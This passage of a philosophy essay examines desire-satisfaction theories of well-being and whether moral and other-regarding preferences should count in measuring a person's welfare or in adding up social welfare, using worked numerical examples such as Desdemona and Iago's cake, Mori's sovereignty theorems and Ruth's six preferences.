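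Heathwood's Desire Satisfactionism isn't just a way around Overvold's argument, because there are other reasons to prefer it to Life Preferentism. Suppose someone wants to go cycling and doesn't know that it will rain. Life Preferentism needs an information requirement to avoid implying that cycling is best for him. Desire Satisfactionism gives the right answer without one because it counts how much he will want to be indoors once he is wet. Life Preferentism also implies that the same life could be best for a person on Monday but not on Friday, since people change their minds about which whole life they prefer. Heathwood thinks it makes no more sense to ask how good a life is relative to a time than to ask how long it is relative to a time.

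### Alice's Friday night

The father's loss lies mostly in the future. Heathwood considers a second argument from self-sacrifice, in which someone gives up a good she could be enjoying now. Alice badly wants to go to the disco with her friends on Friday night, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. She knows all the relevant facts and stays the whole evening. According to the argument, she must want to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco, so she must get more desire satisfaction there. Desire Satisfactionism then seems to imply that she sacrifices nothing.

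The mistake, according to Heathwood, is in the step from what Alice wants more to what satisfies her more. To find out how good the disco would have been for her, we have to look at the desires she would have had at the disco. She would probably have wanted to keep dancing and to hear the next song, and thought less about the soup kitchen. Some invented numbers again make this clearer:

| Where Alice is | Desire to be at the soup kitchen | Desire to be at the disco | Balance |
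|---|---|---|---|
| Soup kitchen | 60 | 40 | 60 − 40 = +20 |
| Disco | 20 | 90 | 90 − 20 = +70 |

Alice prefers staying at the soup kitchen to going to the disco, by 60 to 40. But the disco would have been better for her by 50, so she makes a sacrifice by staying.

A critic can suppose instead that Alice's desires would have been the same at the disco. The disco would then have scored 40 − 60 = −20, making the soup kitchen better for her. Heathwood accepts this and denies that it is a problem. He argues that Alice is getting what she most wants, that she will miss nothing later, and that she would have spent the evening at the disco wishing she were somewhere else. Given this, he thinks it is no longer clear that she is worse off at the soup kitchen, and we can admire her for going there whether or not she is.

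Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, isn't satisfied with this. He imagines someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution, which is dull but important, when they could be lying in the park. Leafleting feels like a sacrifice at the time because it feels like acting against one's strongest desires. Heathwood's theory can't account for that feeling if people always do what they most want. Mariqueo-Russell therefore denies that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. The volunteer's desire for the park might have a strength of 60 and the desire to help a strength of 40, but the volunteer still helps. Helping then does the volunteer some good, though less than the park would have done.

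Mariqueo-Russell supports this with evidence about depression. One man with severe depression wanted so much to go to his son's wedding that he had electroshock therapy beforehand, though he had always hated the idea of it. On the day he couldn't get out of bed, and he was heartbroken. It would be perverse to say that he didn't really want to go. Mariqueo-Russell answers the possible objection that the man had a stronger aversion to going by pointing out that severely depressed people tend to report a lack of motivation, not an aversion to acting.

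### What happens to the extended ordering

Heathwood saves the desire theory by giving up the overall ranking as a measure of welfare. He rejects Life Preferentism, which treats a person's extended ordering of lives as an ordering of how good those lives are for the person. In the example with a strength of 100, the father's extended ordering puts the early death first, while Heathwood's theory puts the longer life first. Someone who wants to use the ordering to measure welfare therefore can't defend it with Heathwood's reply.

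A measurer would also struggle to get what his theory requires from the ordering. Mara's gambles showed how much weight she gives her promise when she decides. To apply Desire Satisfactionism, a measurer would have to know what she would want during the drive and during the job, and for as long afterwards as the choice makes a difference. She will live through only one of the two afternoons, and her choices can't show what she would have wanted in the other. Preferences were attractive because they could be observed, and a measurer who adopts this theory loses much of that advantage. If Mariqueo-Russell is right, Mara's choices may not even show how strong her desires are now. The figure of 8 would measure how strongly her promise motivates her, which could be more or less than how much she wants to keep it.

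The theory also keeps moral reasons in the measure, because it counts every desire. The sons' schooling adds 100 to the father's welfare, and the rain forest still adds something to Ana's.

### Doing best by acting on principle

A defender of the inclusive account could instead accept Overvold's conclusion and hold that people of principle do best by acting on their principles. On this view, the father would have betrayed what he cared about most by staying alive, so the longer life would have been worse for him, however pleasant. Overvold's own restricted theory leaves open a similar idea, that if acting morally is one of a person's major interests, doing so may never be against their interest. Brandt calls this idea ingenious but "a bit counterintuitive". Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, takes nearly the opposite view, that what we morally ought to do almost always conflicts with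 what we ought to do out of self-interest.

The defence is partly right, since helping others often does seem to make people's lives go better. But the inclusive account also requires the value of virtue to a person to match its weight in her choices every time. Suppose keeping her promise is good for Mara in itself, and adds v units to the 4 she gets from the drive. The job would give her 10, so keeping the promise is best for her only if v is more than 6. For her extended scores to measure her welfare, v has to be exactly 8, the weight she gives the promise when she decides. If v were 5, virtue would be a large part of her good, but she would still lose 1 unit by being virtuous. The claim that virtue benefits people gives no reason to expect an exact match.

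The defence also doesn't fit well with a preference theory. If keeping promises is good for Mara because it is virtuous, it would be just as good for someone who doesn't care about promises, and that person's ranking would be wrong about their own welfare. If it is good for her only because she prefers it, its virtue doesn't explain why it is good for her. The inclusive theorist would then have to say that satisfying any other preference is good for the person too, even if the preference is bad. Mariqueo-Russell mentions people who would sacrifice themselves to save a loved one even though they know that the loved one will go on to do great harm. They aren't acting on principle, but the inclusive account implies that the sacrifice is best for them too. Much of what people put ahead of themselves is a particular attachment of this kind. Sen points out in *Rational Fools* that families, friends,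 local communities and social classes have claims on people that lie between the claims of oneself and those of everyone.

The defence is most plausible for people who do their duty gladly. It is less plausible for someone who could safely cheat on her taxes but pays them in full because she thinks she should, and resents doing so. Mariqueo-Russell observes that people commit tax fraud largely because it benefits them, at everyone else's expense, which is part of what makes it reprehensible. If honesty were always better for an honest person, this taxpayer would have nothing to resent. A defender might say that she is wrong about her own good, and that her integrity is worth more to her than the money. That may be true, but one of the main reasons for using preferences was to respect people's own judgement, and she judges that she is worse off.

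The defence is even harder to apply to wishes that come true without the person knowing. In Derek Parfit's example, someone meets a stranger on a train, learns that the stranger is ill and hopes for a cure. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without the traveller knowing. On the inclusive account, the recovery makes the traveller's life go better. Virtue can't explain this, because the traveller would have been just as kind if the stranger had died. Brandt would say that the recovery does the traveller no good, since we don't think an event worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it occurs. But ignorance may not be the whole problem. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett (2025) imagines that the traveller keeps hoping for years and then hears the good news. Barrett still doesn't think that the recovery itself makes the traveller better off.

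Barrett's own solution is that a thing is good for a person to the extent that they want it *for their own sake*. On his view, a desire involves a person, an object, a strength and a *target*, the one for whose sake the person wants the object. A man may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the desire may be equally strong either way. The father with the insurance policy presumably wanted the schooling mainly for his sons' sake. He could therefore do what he most wanted and still be worse off, because his death frustrated so much of what he wanted for his own sake.

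On Barrett's theory, someone who wants to be morally upright for her own sake, as a personal project, benefits from being so, while someone who wants it for other people's sake, or for nobody's in particular, doesn't. Barrett thinks both verdicts are intuitive, and they seem to separate the cheerful volunteer from the resentful taxpayer fairly well. But his theory is an exclusive account, and using it requires knowing for whose sake a person has each desire, which the extended ordering doesn't show. Two men might make the same sacrifices to help their daughters win the award, accept the same gambles, and give the same ranking, even though one wants it for his daughter's sake and the other for his own.

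## Adding up people's orderings

Desdemona and Iago have to divide a cake. Iago wants all of it, but Desdemona wants each of them to have half because she thinks that is fair. She isn't especially fond of Iago, and she would happily eat the whole cake if the rest would otherwise go to waste. The example comes from *Ordinal Utilitarianism* (Gibbard 1987), a paper on the economist Kenneth Arrow's critique of utilitarianism. Sobel uses it to test the inclusive account, on which a person's extended ordering measures their welfare.

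On that account, the best outcome for Iago is the whole cake and the best outcome for Desdemona is half of it. A measurer who wants to treat them equally might give Desdemona a quarter and Iago three quarters, since each would then be a quarter of a cake away from what they most wanted. Gibbard thinks Desdemona should object, because her commitment to a fair division isn't on a par with Iago's wish to have everything. She already took his interests into account when she formed her preference, so the measurer counts them twice.

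Sobel adds that the compromise may not stop at a quarter. Suppose Desdemona's own moral view is that people should do whatever the measurer's theory recommends. She now prefers a quarter of the cake for herself. On the inclusive account this changes what is best for her, so the measurer has to split the difference again, this time between a quarter and nothing. Her preferred share falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and on towards zero, and the process ends only when she most wants Iago to have the whole cake. The same thing can happen within one life, if a person is prudent at one time and imprudent at another. The prudent self gives up something to accommodate the imprudent self's wishes, then loses more when the measurer combines their preferences.

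Few people hold a moral theory that would make them revise their preferences like this. Someone who simply thinks equal shares are fair would stop at a quarter, which is still only half of what she would get by being as greedy as Iago.

Arrow didn't have a solution. According to Sobel, he told Gibbard in reply that the problem had always bothered him, though he hadn't said so in print. He wrote that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", but that he found it hard to state a coherent position.

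Sobel also asks who could care about the total. Arrow quoted with approval the economist Abram Bergson's description of a public official who is more or less ethically neutral and aims only to implement other people's values. On the inclusive account, ordinary citizens' concern for fairness is already counted in their own welfare, so they have no further concern that could lead them to support a fair total when it is worse for them. Yet people who write about social choice seem to think their method is fair, not just that they happen to like it. Sobel proposes letting Desdemona choose which of her concerns the measurer counts, once she knows how the measurer will use her answer.

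### Counting one interest twice

A simple model shows how much this *double counting* can cost someone. A and B share 10 units of some good. The utility each gets from their own share is its natural logarithm, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. A cares only about A's share. B also cares about A's utility, but only half as much as about B's own:

U_A = ln a

U_B = ln b + 0.5 ln a

The sum is 1.5 ln a + ln b. Since a + b = 10, the sum is highest when 1.5/a = 1/b, because moving a little from one person to the other then makes no difference to it. A therefore gets 6 units and B gets 4. If the measurer had added only ln a and ln b, each would have got 5.

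| B's attitude to A | Weight B gives A's utility | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 1 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Sympathetic | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Resentful | −0.5 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

B loses a unit by being sympathetic and gains 1.67 by being resentful. If the sympathetic B had decided alone, B would have kept 6.67 units and given A the rest. B's own extended ordering even ranks the equal split (a score of 2.41) above the division that results from counting that ordering in full (2.28).

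The penalty also depends on how the measurer scales people's utilities. In the table, an impartial B gets a third of the total, but B's weights add up to 2 and A's only to 1, so B's preferences count for more in the sum. If the measurer gives each person the same total weight, B's weights become 0.5 and 0.5, the sum becomes 1.5 ln a + 0.5 ln b, and B gets 2.5 units, the same quarter share that Desdemona gets of the cake. In this model, when each person has the same total weight, B always gets half the share that B would have chosen.

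Double counting doesn't change the division here if people care about each other equally. If A also gave B's utility a weight of 0.5, the sum would be 1.5 ln a + 1.5 ln b, and A and B would get 5 units each. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) cites several papers that give conditions under which including concern for others leads to the same conclusions as assuming everyone is selfish. Desdemona and Iago don't meet such conditions.

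### Leaving out preferences about other people

The obvious response is to stop counting preferences about other people. In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what someone has or does themselves, from external preferences, about what others have or do. Suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre, and some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts these residents' preferences, swimmers benefit from the admirers' preferences as well as their own. In Dworkin's more troubling example, racists want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient, although a black patient needs it more.

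Dworkin objected that counting external preferences violates utilitarians' own principle that each person counts for one and nobody for more than one. His objection is about equality, not about what well-being is. It would still apply if the racists really were better off when the white patient got the medicine.

In 1977 Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should ignore antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that people who have them remain members of the moral community, except for the hostile part of their personality. In the model, ignoring these preferences would remove the 1.67 units that B gains by resenting A, but B would still lose a unit by being kind. By the late 1980s Harsanyi wanted to exclude all external preferences, including benevolent ones, because otherwise people with many well-wishers would count for more than people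 with few. Excluding them is hard to reconcile with his principle that only a person's own wants can be the final test of what is good for them, unless he meant only wants about their own lives.

The economist Paul Milgrom argued against counting sympathy when economists add up what people would pay for a project. Suppose a flood wall costs $120 and is worth $100 to A. B cares about A's gains half as much as B's own, so B says the wall is worth another $50. The total is $150, so the wall appears worth building. But if A pays $100, A gains nothing, and B has paid $20 without any benefit. If A pays $60, A gains $40, which is worth $20 to B, but B has to pay the other $60. However they split the cost, at least one of them ends up worse off, because the $50 counts half of A's benefit a second time and leaves out what A would have to pay.

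The result is different if B cares about A's safety but not A's finances. B then values A's safety at $50 whatever A pays. If A pays $80 and B pays $40, A is better off by $20 and B by $10. Economists call this kind of concern *paternalistic*, because B cares about something A has and not about how well off A is in A's own judgment. This concern seems to be common. Mori cites a 2007 experiment by Jacobsson and colleagues, in which people preferred giving others a health treatment to giving them cash.

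Double counting is also no reason to ignore Ana's preference for the forest. The forest has no preferences of its own, so nobody has counted its interests yet. If a government excluded all external preferences, and nobody planned to visit the forest, it would give no weight to saving it, even if every citizen cared about the forest more than their career. Leaving the forest out is probably right for measuring how well Ana's life is going, but much less clearly right for deciding what to do with the forest.

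Mara's promise partly concerns her neighbour, whose interests the measurer has already counted. Suppose the drive to hospital is worth 5 units to the neighbour, and Mara would feel no guilt about cancelling. If we count only what each of them gets for themselves, the drive is worth 4 to Mara and 5 to her neighbour, a total of 9. The job is worth 10, so Mara should take it. If we include her penalty of 8 for breaking the promise, the job is worth only 2. Some of that 8 may reflect the neighbour's need for the drive, which would then count twice. But if 5 units are for the neighbour's need and 3 are for the promise itself, removing the duplication leaves the job at 7, and the drive is still better. Ignoring all of Mara's moral reasons also removes the 3 units for the promise itself, which makes the job come out ahead.

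### The case for counting them

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that a taste for fairness should count like any other taste. If someone gets satisfaction from living under fair laws, that satisfaction is part of their well-being, just as enjoyment of art or wine would be, and should count in proportion to its strength. Kaplow and Shavell reject giving fairness any weight that doesn't come from people's preferences.

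Their argument relies on the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should rank the first higher. Suppose two policies give everyone exactly the same utility, but an official prefers the first because it is fairer. If the second policy also gave everyone a little money, everyone would prefer it, but the official would still choose the first if the amount were small enough. An official who gives fairness any independent weight will sometimes face a choice like this and go against what everyone wants.

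This is a good argument against officials who impose their own idea of fairness, but it doesn't show that a taste for fairness is part of a person's well-being. The Pareto principle could be about what everyone prefers or what makes everyone better off. These are the same only on the inclusive account, which Kaplow and Shavell in effect assume by including everything a person values in that person's well-being. Someone who thinks the father with the insurance policy sacrificed himself can agree that officials shouldn't make everyone worse off for the sake of fairness, and still not count the father's concern for his sons as part of the father's welfare.

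Other economists start from evidence about what people want. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes Fehr and Charness's (2025) review of experiments. Because many people are altruistic or averse to inequality, Fehr and Charness think it makes little sense to calculate optimal policies as if people cared only about their own consumption. They ask whether economics isn't "built on a deep commitment to respect individuals' preferences".

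Manski proposes making social welfare a function of everyone's utilities, where each person's utility function covers whole states of society. A person may care about consequences for others, equality of opportunity, or deontological rules. Sen had criticised *welfarism*, which judges social states only by the welfare people have in them, as very restrictive. Manski finds this puzzling, because the concept of utility places no restrictions on what people care about. But Sen meant personal welfare, which these broader utilities don't measure.

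Manski also quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who reports that it is standard to ignore altruism and jealousy so that the allocation of resources doesn't depend on how much benevolence and malevolence people happen to feel. Manski takes this practice to be a way of simplifying the analysis, but the reason Fleurbaey gives also looks like one of principle, close to Dworkin's. Manski accepts that some people may favour discrimination against certain groups, and his general framework can include their preferences. Anyone who uses it to decide who gets the scarce medicine needs a further reason to exclude those preferences.

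Economists may have found it easy to ignore such concerns because they don't always affect what people do. Manski proves that people with strong views about equality choose exactly as selfish people would under certain conditions, mainly that each person's effect on society is negligible and that their concern for equality doesn't change how they rank their own options. A rich person who would vote for higher taxes on the rich may still work and save as if she cared only about her own income, because she can't noticeably change the distribution of wealth by working less. If she could set the tax rates, she might choose to be poorer, but someone who looked only at her private choices would miss this.

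People who all want equity may still want incompatible things. If a treatment works better for one group than for another, doctors can't both treat the groups at the same rate and get the same results in each. One citizen may want equal rates and another equal results, so recording only that both want equity doesn't show which policy either of them prefers.

### Sovereignty and the Pareto principle

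Suppose eleven motorcyclists each gain 3 units from riding without a helmet. Each also worries about the others, and loses half a unit for every other rider who goes without one.

Mori proposes a principle of *individual sovereignty*: if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as that person does. If everyone is wearing a helmet and one rider takes hers off, only her own outcome changes, and she prefers it, so society must rank the new outcome higher. The same is true as each of the other ten riders takes off a helmet in turn. By transitivity, society must prefer that no one wears a helmet to all eleven wearing one. But every rider prefers that all eleven wear one, because each would give up 3 units and gain 10 × 0.5 = 5. The Pareto principle therefore requires society to prefer that too.

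No consistent ranking can satisfy both principles in this case. Sen proved a similar result in 1970, using a weaker principle that gives each person the final say over only one pair of options. The riders could solve their practical problem by all signing an agreement to wear helmets, but society's ranking would still have to violate one of the principles.

Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, conclude that if society keeps the Pareto principle, its ranking must closely reflect people's ethical views. For example, how much people dislike income inequality among strangers tightly limits how much society can dislike inequality. And if people are paternalistic about each other's choices, society must be paternalistic too. As Mori describes their model, each person's utility is the sum of a part about their own consumption and a part about everyone's consumption. Any social welfare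 function that increases with each person's utility then depends almost entirely on the second part.

A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose a million people each give a weight of 1 to their own comfort and only 0.001 to each stranger's safety. One rider's choice of helmet then affects her own utility with a weight of 1 and everyone else's with a combined weight of about 1,000. Her own view of her life makes up about 0.1 percent of the total. (The calculation assumes that people's concern for each stranger doesn't shrink as the population grows.)

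Eden and Piacquadio present this as a reason to think people's ethical views are informative about what is ethical. That may be reasonable for a society deciding how to tax and regulate its members. But it fails as a measure of the rider's welfare, since 99.9 percent of the result would come from what strangers want for her.

When people have paternalistic preferences, keeping the full Pareto principle therefore means giving up sovereignty. Someone who wants to keep sovereignty has to let society reject some options that everyone prefers all things considered, but can still accept a weaker Pareto principle that applies only to people's preferences about their own lives. Tuzet, in *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*, also redefines the Pareto approach, using John Stuart Mill's harm principle to separate internal from external preferences. In the helmet case, a weaker principle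 of this kind wouldn't conflict with sovereignty, because each rider, considering only her own life, would rather go without a helmet.

### Weighting people's self-regarding utilities

Mori keeps sovereignty and works out what else follows. He assumes that people satisfy *mutual independence*, which means that they don't care how their own outcomes are correlated with other people's. Suppose B can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, A and B both win a prize on heads and neither wins on tails. In the second, A wins on heads and B wins on tails. Each of them has a 50 percent chance of winning either way, so mutual independence requires B to be indifferent. For someone who also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, this is equivalent to having a utility function with two separate parts:

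total utility = self-regarding utility + other-regarding utility.

The sympathetic B's function has this form, with ln b as the self-regarding part and 0.5 ln a as the other-regarding part.

By Theorem 1, a society whose own preferences satisfy the same axioms respects sovereignty if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, with positive weights. If two lotteries give B the same chances and give everyone else the same joint chances, B is indifferent between them by mutual independence, so society must be indifferent too by sovereignty. Society's utility must therefore also split into a part about B and a part about everyone else. Sovereignty requires the part about B to rank lotteries over B's outcomes as B does, so it must be a positive multiple of B's self-regarding utility, plus a constant. Repeating this argument for each person leaves only self-regarding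 utilities in the sum.

Preferences about other people can still affect the weights, which leaves room for double counting. The sum that gave A 6 units and B 4 was 1.5 ln a + ln b. It respects sovereignty because it is a positively weighted sum of self-regarding utilities. B's sympathy only adds weight to something A already wants, so society doesn't overrule A about A's own life, but A still gets more than B because B is kind.

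To choose the weights, Mori makes the stronger assumption that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, and judges each person's outcomes as that person would. We can then ask how each member of society compares an improvement for Lee with an improvement for Max. Someone might value Lee's improvement twice as much, so that a 50 percent chance of it is as good as Max's improvement for certain. Theorem 2 states that, with at least three people, society must take the geometric mean of everyone's ratios if it meets three conditions:

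- *Independence of outside concerns*: if a choice affects only some people, society's ranking depends only on preferences about those people.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone has the same preferences, society has them too.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who holds which preferences.

The ordinary average would lead to contradictions. Suppose three people value Lee's improvement at 2, 1 and ½ times Max's. The average is 7/6, so society would value Lee's improvement more than Max's. But the same people value Max's improvement at ½, 1 and 2 times Lee's, and the average is again 7/6, so society would also value Max's more than Lee's. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 1 in both directions.

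Geometric weights can violate the Pareto principle even when nobody is paternalistic. Mori gives an example with three people, whom we can call Kim, Lee and Max. Kim gives everyone a weight of 1. Lee and Max each give a weight of 1 to Kim and themselves but only ⅛ to each other. Society's weights are then 1 for Kim and ½ each for Lee and Max. Suppose a policy takes 17 units from Kim and gives 16 each to Lee and Max. Kim supports it, because −17 + 16 + 16 = 15. Lee and Max each support it, because −17 + 16 + 2 = 1. But society rejects it, because −17 + 8 + 8 = −1.

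Independence of outside concerns causes the trouble here, not sovereignty, since a simple sum of their utilities would respect sovereignty and approve the policy. *Relative utilitarianism*, which rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding, violates independence but satisfies unanimity, anonymity and, under these assumptions, sovereignty. As Mori points out, its comparison between two people depends on how much each cares about others, as it did when the impartial B lost a further part of the 10 units through rescaling.

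Geometric weights don't protect generous people either. Suppose A cares about A's own utility a thousand times as much as B's, while B and a third person care about A and B equally. The geometric mean of these ratios (1,000, 1 and 1) is 10, so with logarithmic utilities A would get ten times as much as B because A is more selfish. Mori also worries that society would inherit people's prejudices, and might give more weight to someone with many friends or a large family than to someone without them. He thinks that if existing political systems weigh people roughly like this, it helps to justify courts and constitutions that don't respond directly to what people prefer. The simplest way to avoid the problem when measuring well-being is to choose the weights on other grounds, for instance by treating everyone equally. Theorem 1 allows this, though it doesn't show how to put different people's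 utilities on a common scale.

Neither theorem covers Desdemona. She cares about how her share compares with Iago's, so she would presumably prefer a coin toss where they both win or both lose to one where only one of them wins. Mutual independence rules out this preference. Mori's assumptions allow people to care about fairness among others, but not between others and themselves.

Sovereignty also has no effect in the cake example if none of the cake can go to waste. Whatever Desdemona gives up goes to Iago, so no two divisions differ only in what she gets. Mori finds the same problem in assigning three houses to three people when each person must have one, and shows that it disappears if a house can stay empty. If some of the cake can go to waste, we can hold Iago's slice fixed and ask Desdemona whether she would like a bigger slice for herself. She would, since she said she would eat the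 whole cake if the rest were going to waste.

This suggests a better way to divide the cake, which is to count only each person's wish for more cake for themselves. If they enjoy cake equally and each extra slice adds less than the one before, they get half each, which Desdemona thought was fair. But her answer shows only that she prefers a bigger slice to a smaller one. How much she values the difference may depend on how much Iago has. If it does, her utility has no separate self-regarding part to add up.

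## Separating preferences about one's own good from the rest

Desdemona's preferences about her own share of the cake were easy to pick out, but most preferences are harder to sort. People want strangers to recover from illness, their teams to win and their countries to prosper. The philosopher James Griffin complained that "one's desires spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of them can't plausibly affect one's own well-being. Barrett, following Stephen Darwall, calls this the *scope problem*. Anyone who thinks the father with the insurance policy really sacrificed himself, but still wants to measure well-being by preferences, needs a rule for excluding some of them. In 1998 Sobel called working out such a rule "a scandalously neglected task".

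We can test the rules on an example. Suppose Ruth is fully informed and has six preferences:

- She wants to be healthy, and she enjoys it when she is.
- She wants to keep her promise to repay a loan. She thinks she ought to, but the idea doesn't appeal to her at all.
- She wants never to kill anyone, because she thinks killing is wrong.
- She wants her son to thrive after her death, because she loves him.
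- She wants her football team to win, and she is miserable when it loses.
- She wants a distant rain forest to survive, because she thinks we owe it to later generations. She will never see it and has no strong feelings about it.

### Six rules

Philosophers have proposed at least six ways to decide which of these preferences bear on Ruth's well-being.

- *Non-moral*: a preference counts unless it is a moral one.
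- *Existence*: a preference counts only if the thing she wants to happen at a given time logically requires her to exist at that time, and she wants it because of her own essential part in it. This is Mark Overvold's rule.
- *Own life*: a preference counts if it is about her own life. Derek Parfit called this the Success Theory.
- *Attraction*: a preference counts only if she is genuinely attracted to what she wants, and not merely disposed to pursue it. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, defends this rule.
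- *Care*: something is good for her if a person who cared about her would want it for her sake. Darwall proposed this, and Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, developed a version of it.
- *Informed self*: something is good for her if she would want her actual self to want it, supposing she were fully informed and rational. This is Peter Railton's rule.

The care and informed-self rules don't sort Ruth's own preferences directly. To compare these rules with the other rules, we can ask, for each of the six things, whether a caring friend would want it for Ruth's sake and whether an informed Ruth would want her actual self to want it.

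| What Ruth wants | Non-moral | Existence | Own life | Attraction | Care | Informed self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping her promise | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Never killing | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Her son thriving after her death | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Her team winning | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
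| The forest surviving | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Ruth's health is the only thing that counts under every rule. The non-moral and existence rules give the same result only for her health and the forest.

Because of these differences, the rules can give opposite measurements from the same extended ordering. Suppose Ruth has $10,000 left, which she can use to repay the loan or leave to her son. Her choices between gambles imply weights of 8 for repaying the loan and 6 for leaving the money to her son, so she repays it. On the existence rule, this is better for her, by 8 to 0. On the non-moral rule, leaving the money to her son would have been better for her, by 6 to 0. On the care rule, perhaps neither would do her any good.

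### Loyalties that are neither moral nor selfish

The non-moral rule is the most obvious, and versions of it are old. John Stuart Mill wanted to compare pleasures by the preferences of people who had experienced both, setting aside any feeling of moral obligation. The rule also seems to leave nothing out, because a utilitarian who counts Ruth's non-moral preferences as her well-being can account for her moral concern for others by giving everyone's well-being equal weight in the total.

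Sobel objects that many preferences are neither moral nor about one's own good. People identify with a nation, a religion, a team or a university department, and can care about its success out of proportion to how much they benefit from it. He imagines wanting to maximise the well-being of everyone named David. This would hardly be a moral preference, but satisfying it wouldn't necessarily make his own life better. The non-moral rule would work if all our reasons came from either self-interest or complete impartiality, but many come from somewhere in between.

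Someone could reply that loyalties are moral preferences and should be left out too, but Heathwood thinks that if you deeply want your team to win, it is surely good for you when it does. He points out that hedonists would never exclude the pleasure a fan takes in a victory. He and Sobel can both be right, because Ruth's team can matter to her partly as a source of her own happiness and partly for itself. If so, a rule that counts either all of her preference or none of it will be wrong.

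The rule also has trouble with the moral preferences it is meant to remove. A utilitarian can say that Ruth's concern for other people's welfare is still reflected in the sum of everyone's welfare, but her refusal to kill one person to save several isn't. The utilitarian then has to ignore her refusal or reclassify it as a personal preference, as if her reason for refusing were her own benefit. Sobel thinks this is a bad misunderstanding of people who hold such views. He adds that an ordinary moral upbringing leads people to feel self-respect when they act well. That feeling depends on moral concern, but it clearly affects how their lives go.

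### Outcomes that require the person to exist

Overvold's rule replaces the question of whether a preference is moral with what looks like a purely logical one, whether the preferred outcome requires the person to exist at the time. Ruth can't be healthy in June unless she exists then, but the forest can survive without her.

The second half of the rule, about wanting something because of one's own part in it, answers an objection about wording. A woman can't have a husband unless she exists, so her wish that her husband be happy seems to require her existence. Likewise, Ruth's wish that "my team wins" would seem to require hers. Overvold's amendment excludes each wish if the person wants the outcome whether or not she is involved. It still allows a wish to see the outcome or to cause it.

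The philosopher Thomas Carson remarked that mixed preferences would then require subtraction. Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 10 to her team winning while she watches, and 7 to its winning whether or not she ever finds out. Only the difference of 3 counts towards her well-being. This seems a sensible way to treat a fan's preferences, and it avoids having to count either all of a mixed preference or none of it.

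The rule gives much stranger results for promises. Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 8 to repaying the loan herself and 1 to the lender getting the money back in some other way. Subtracting leaves 7, so the rule counts nearly all of her sense of duty as self-interest. A utilitarian who cared only that the lender got the money would be left with 0, even if she made the same payment. It would be odd if duty benefited people only when they thought of it as specially their own.

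Sobel makes this objection in general terms. Some moral rules are addressed to the agent personally, such as "I will not kill", and can't be replaced by the thought that killings are bad and there should be fewer of them. The existence rule counts a person's wish to obey such rules as part of her own good, but most people think of them as limits on what she may do, whether or not they are good for her. Barrett rejects the existence rule for the same reason, since it implies that doing one's duty adds to one's welfare even at great personal sacrifice.

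A defender might answer that the logic excludes some of these cases. "Ruth kills nobody in June" is true even if Ruth died in May, so it doesn't require her to exist. But this depends on how we describe what she wants. If she wants to refuse to kill when she has the chance, she has to be alive to do it. The answer also doesn't apply to her promise, because only a living person can repay a loan.

Another possible repair is to apply the existence and non-moral rules together. This removes the promise and the ban on killing, but it also excludes her son, her team and the forest. Of the six things Ruth wants, only her health would then be good for her, which is too little. Sobel suspects that the existence rule is already too narrow by itself, because people can have an interest in how their estates are managed after they die. (Others think that nothing can benefit the dead, and Barrett leaves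 the question open because intuitions vary so much.)

### Preferences about one's own life

Parfit's Success Theory is less exact than Overvold's rule, which makes it more flexible. It excludes a traveller's hope that a stranger on the train recovers, because the stranger's recovery isn't part of the traveller's life. But it allows that something can be about a person's life even if it happens after her death.

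The difficulty is deciding what a preference is about. T. M. Scanlon, whom Adler quotes, observed that the chemical composition of a distant star doesn't seem to make his life better, even if he wants it to be made of certain elements. He made an exception for an astronomer whose life's work was a theory about that star. Similarly, the forest's survival has nothing to do with Ruth's life as we have described it, but if she had campaigned for the forest for thirty years, the success of much of her life would depend on its survival. Her preference about her son is about his life if she only wants him to thrive, but it is partly about her own if she wants to have been a good mother.

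The distinction is plausible, and a measurer could ask Ruth about her projects. But keeping promises and not killing people are also things she does with her life. If every preference about her own conduct counts, the Success Theory treats duty the same way Overvold's rule does. If only some count, we need another rule to choose among them.

Adler doubts that simply requiring Ruth to know when her preferences are satisfied would work. If she wants something for moral reasons, it is hard to see why learning that it has happened would benefit her. Requiring her to enjoy it as well would exclude too much. He thinks a person can benefit from a faithful spouse or the respect of colleagues without ever feeling happy about it, and arguably without ever knowing.

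### Two senses of "prefer"

Heathwood rejects all of these restrictions on what a preference can be about and instead restricts how a person must want something. In his example, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You claim to be full because you think that is the selfless thing to do. You crave the slice all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently.

As with Alice's evening at the soup kitchen, no loss of future satisfactions can explain why this is a sacrifice. In 2011 Heathwood was willing to accept that Alice might not be worse off. In 2019 he argued instead that "want" has two senses. In the *behavioural* sense, you want whatever you are disposed to pursue, so you wanted your friend to have the slice. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, you want what appeals to you or excites you, so you wanted to eat it yourself. On Heathwood's theory only attraction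 matters for well-being, so giving up the slice was a sacrifice.

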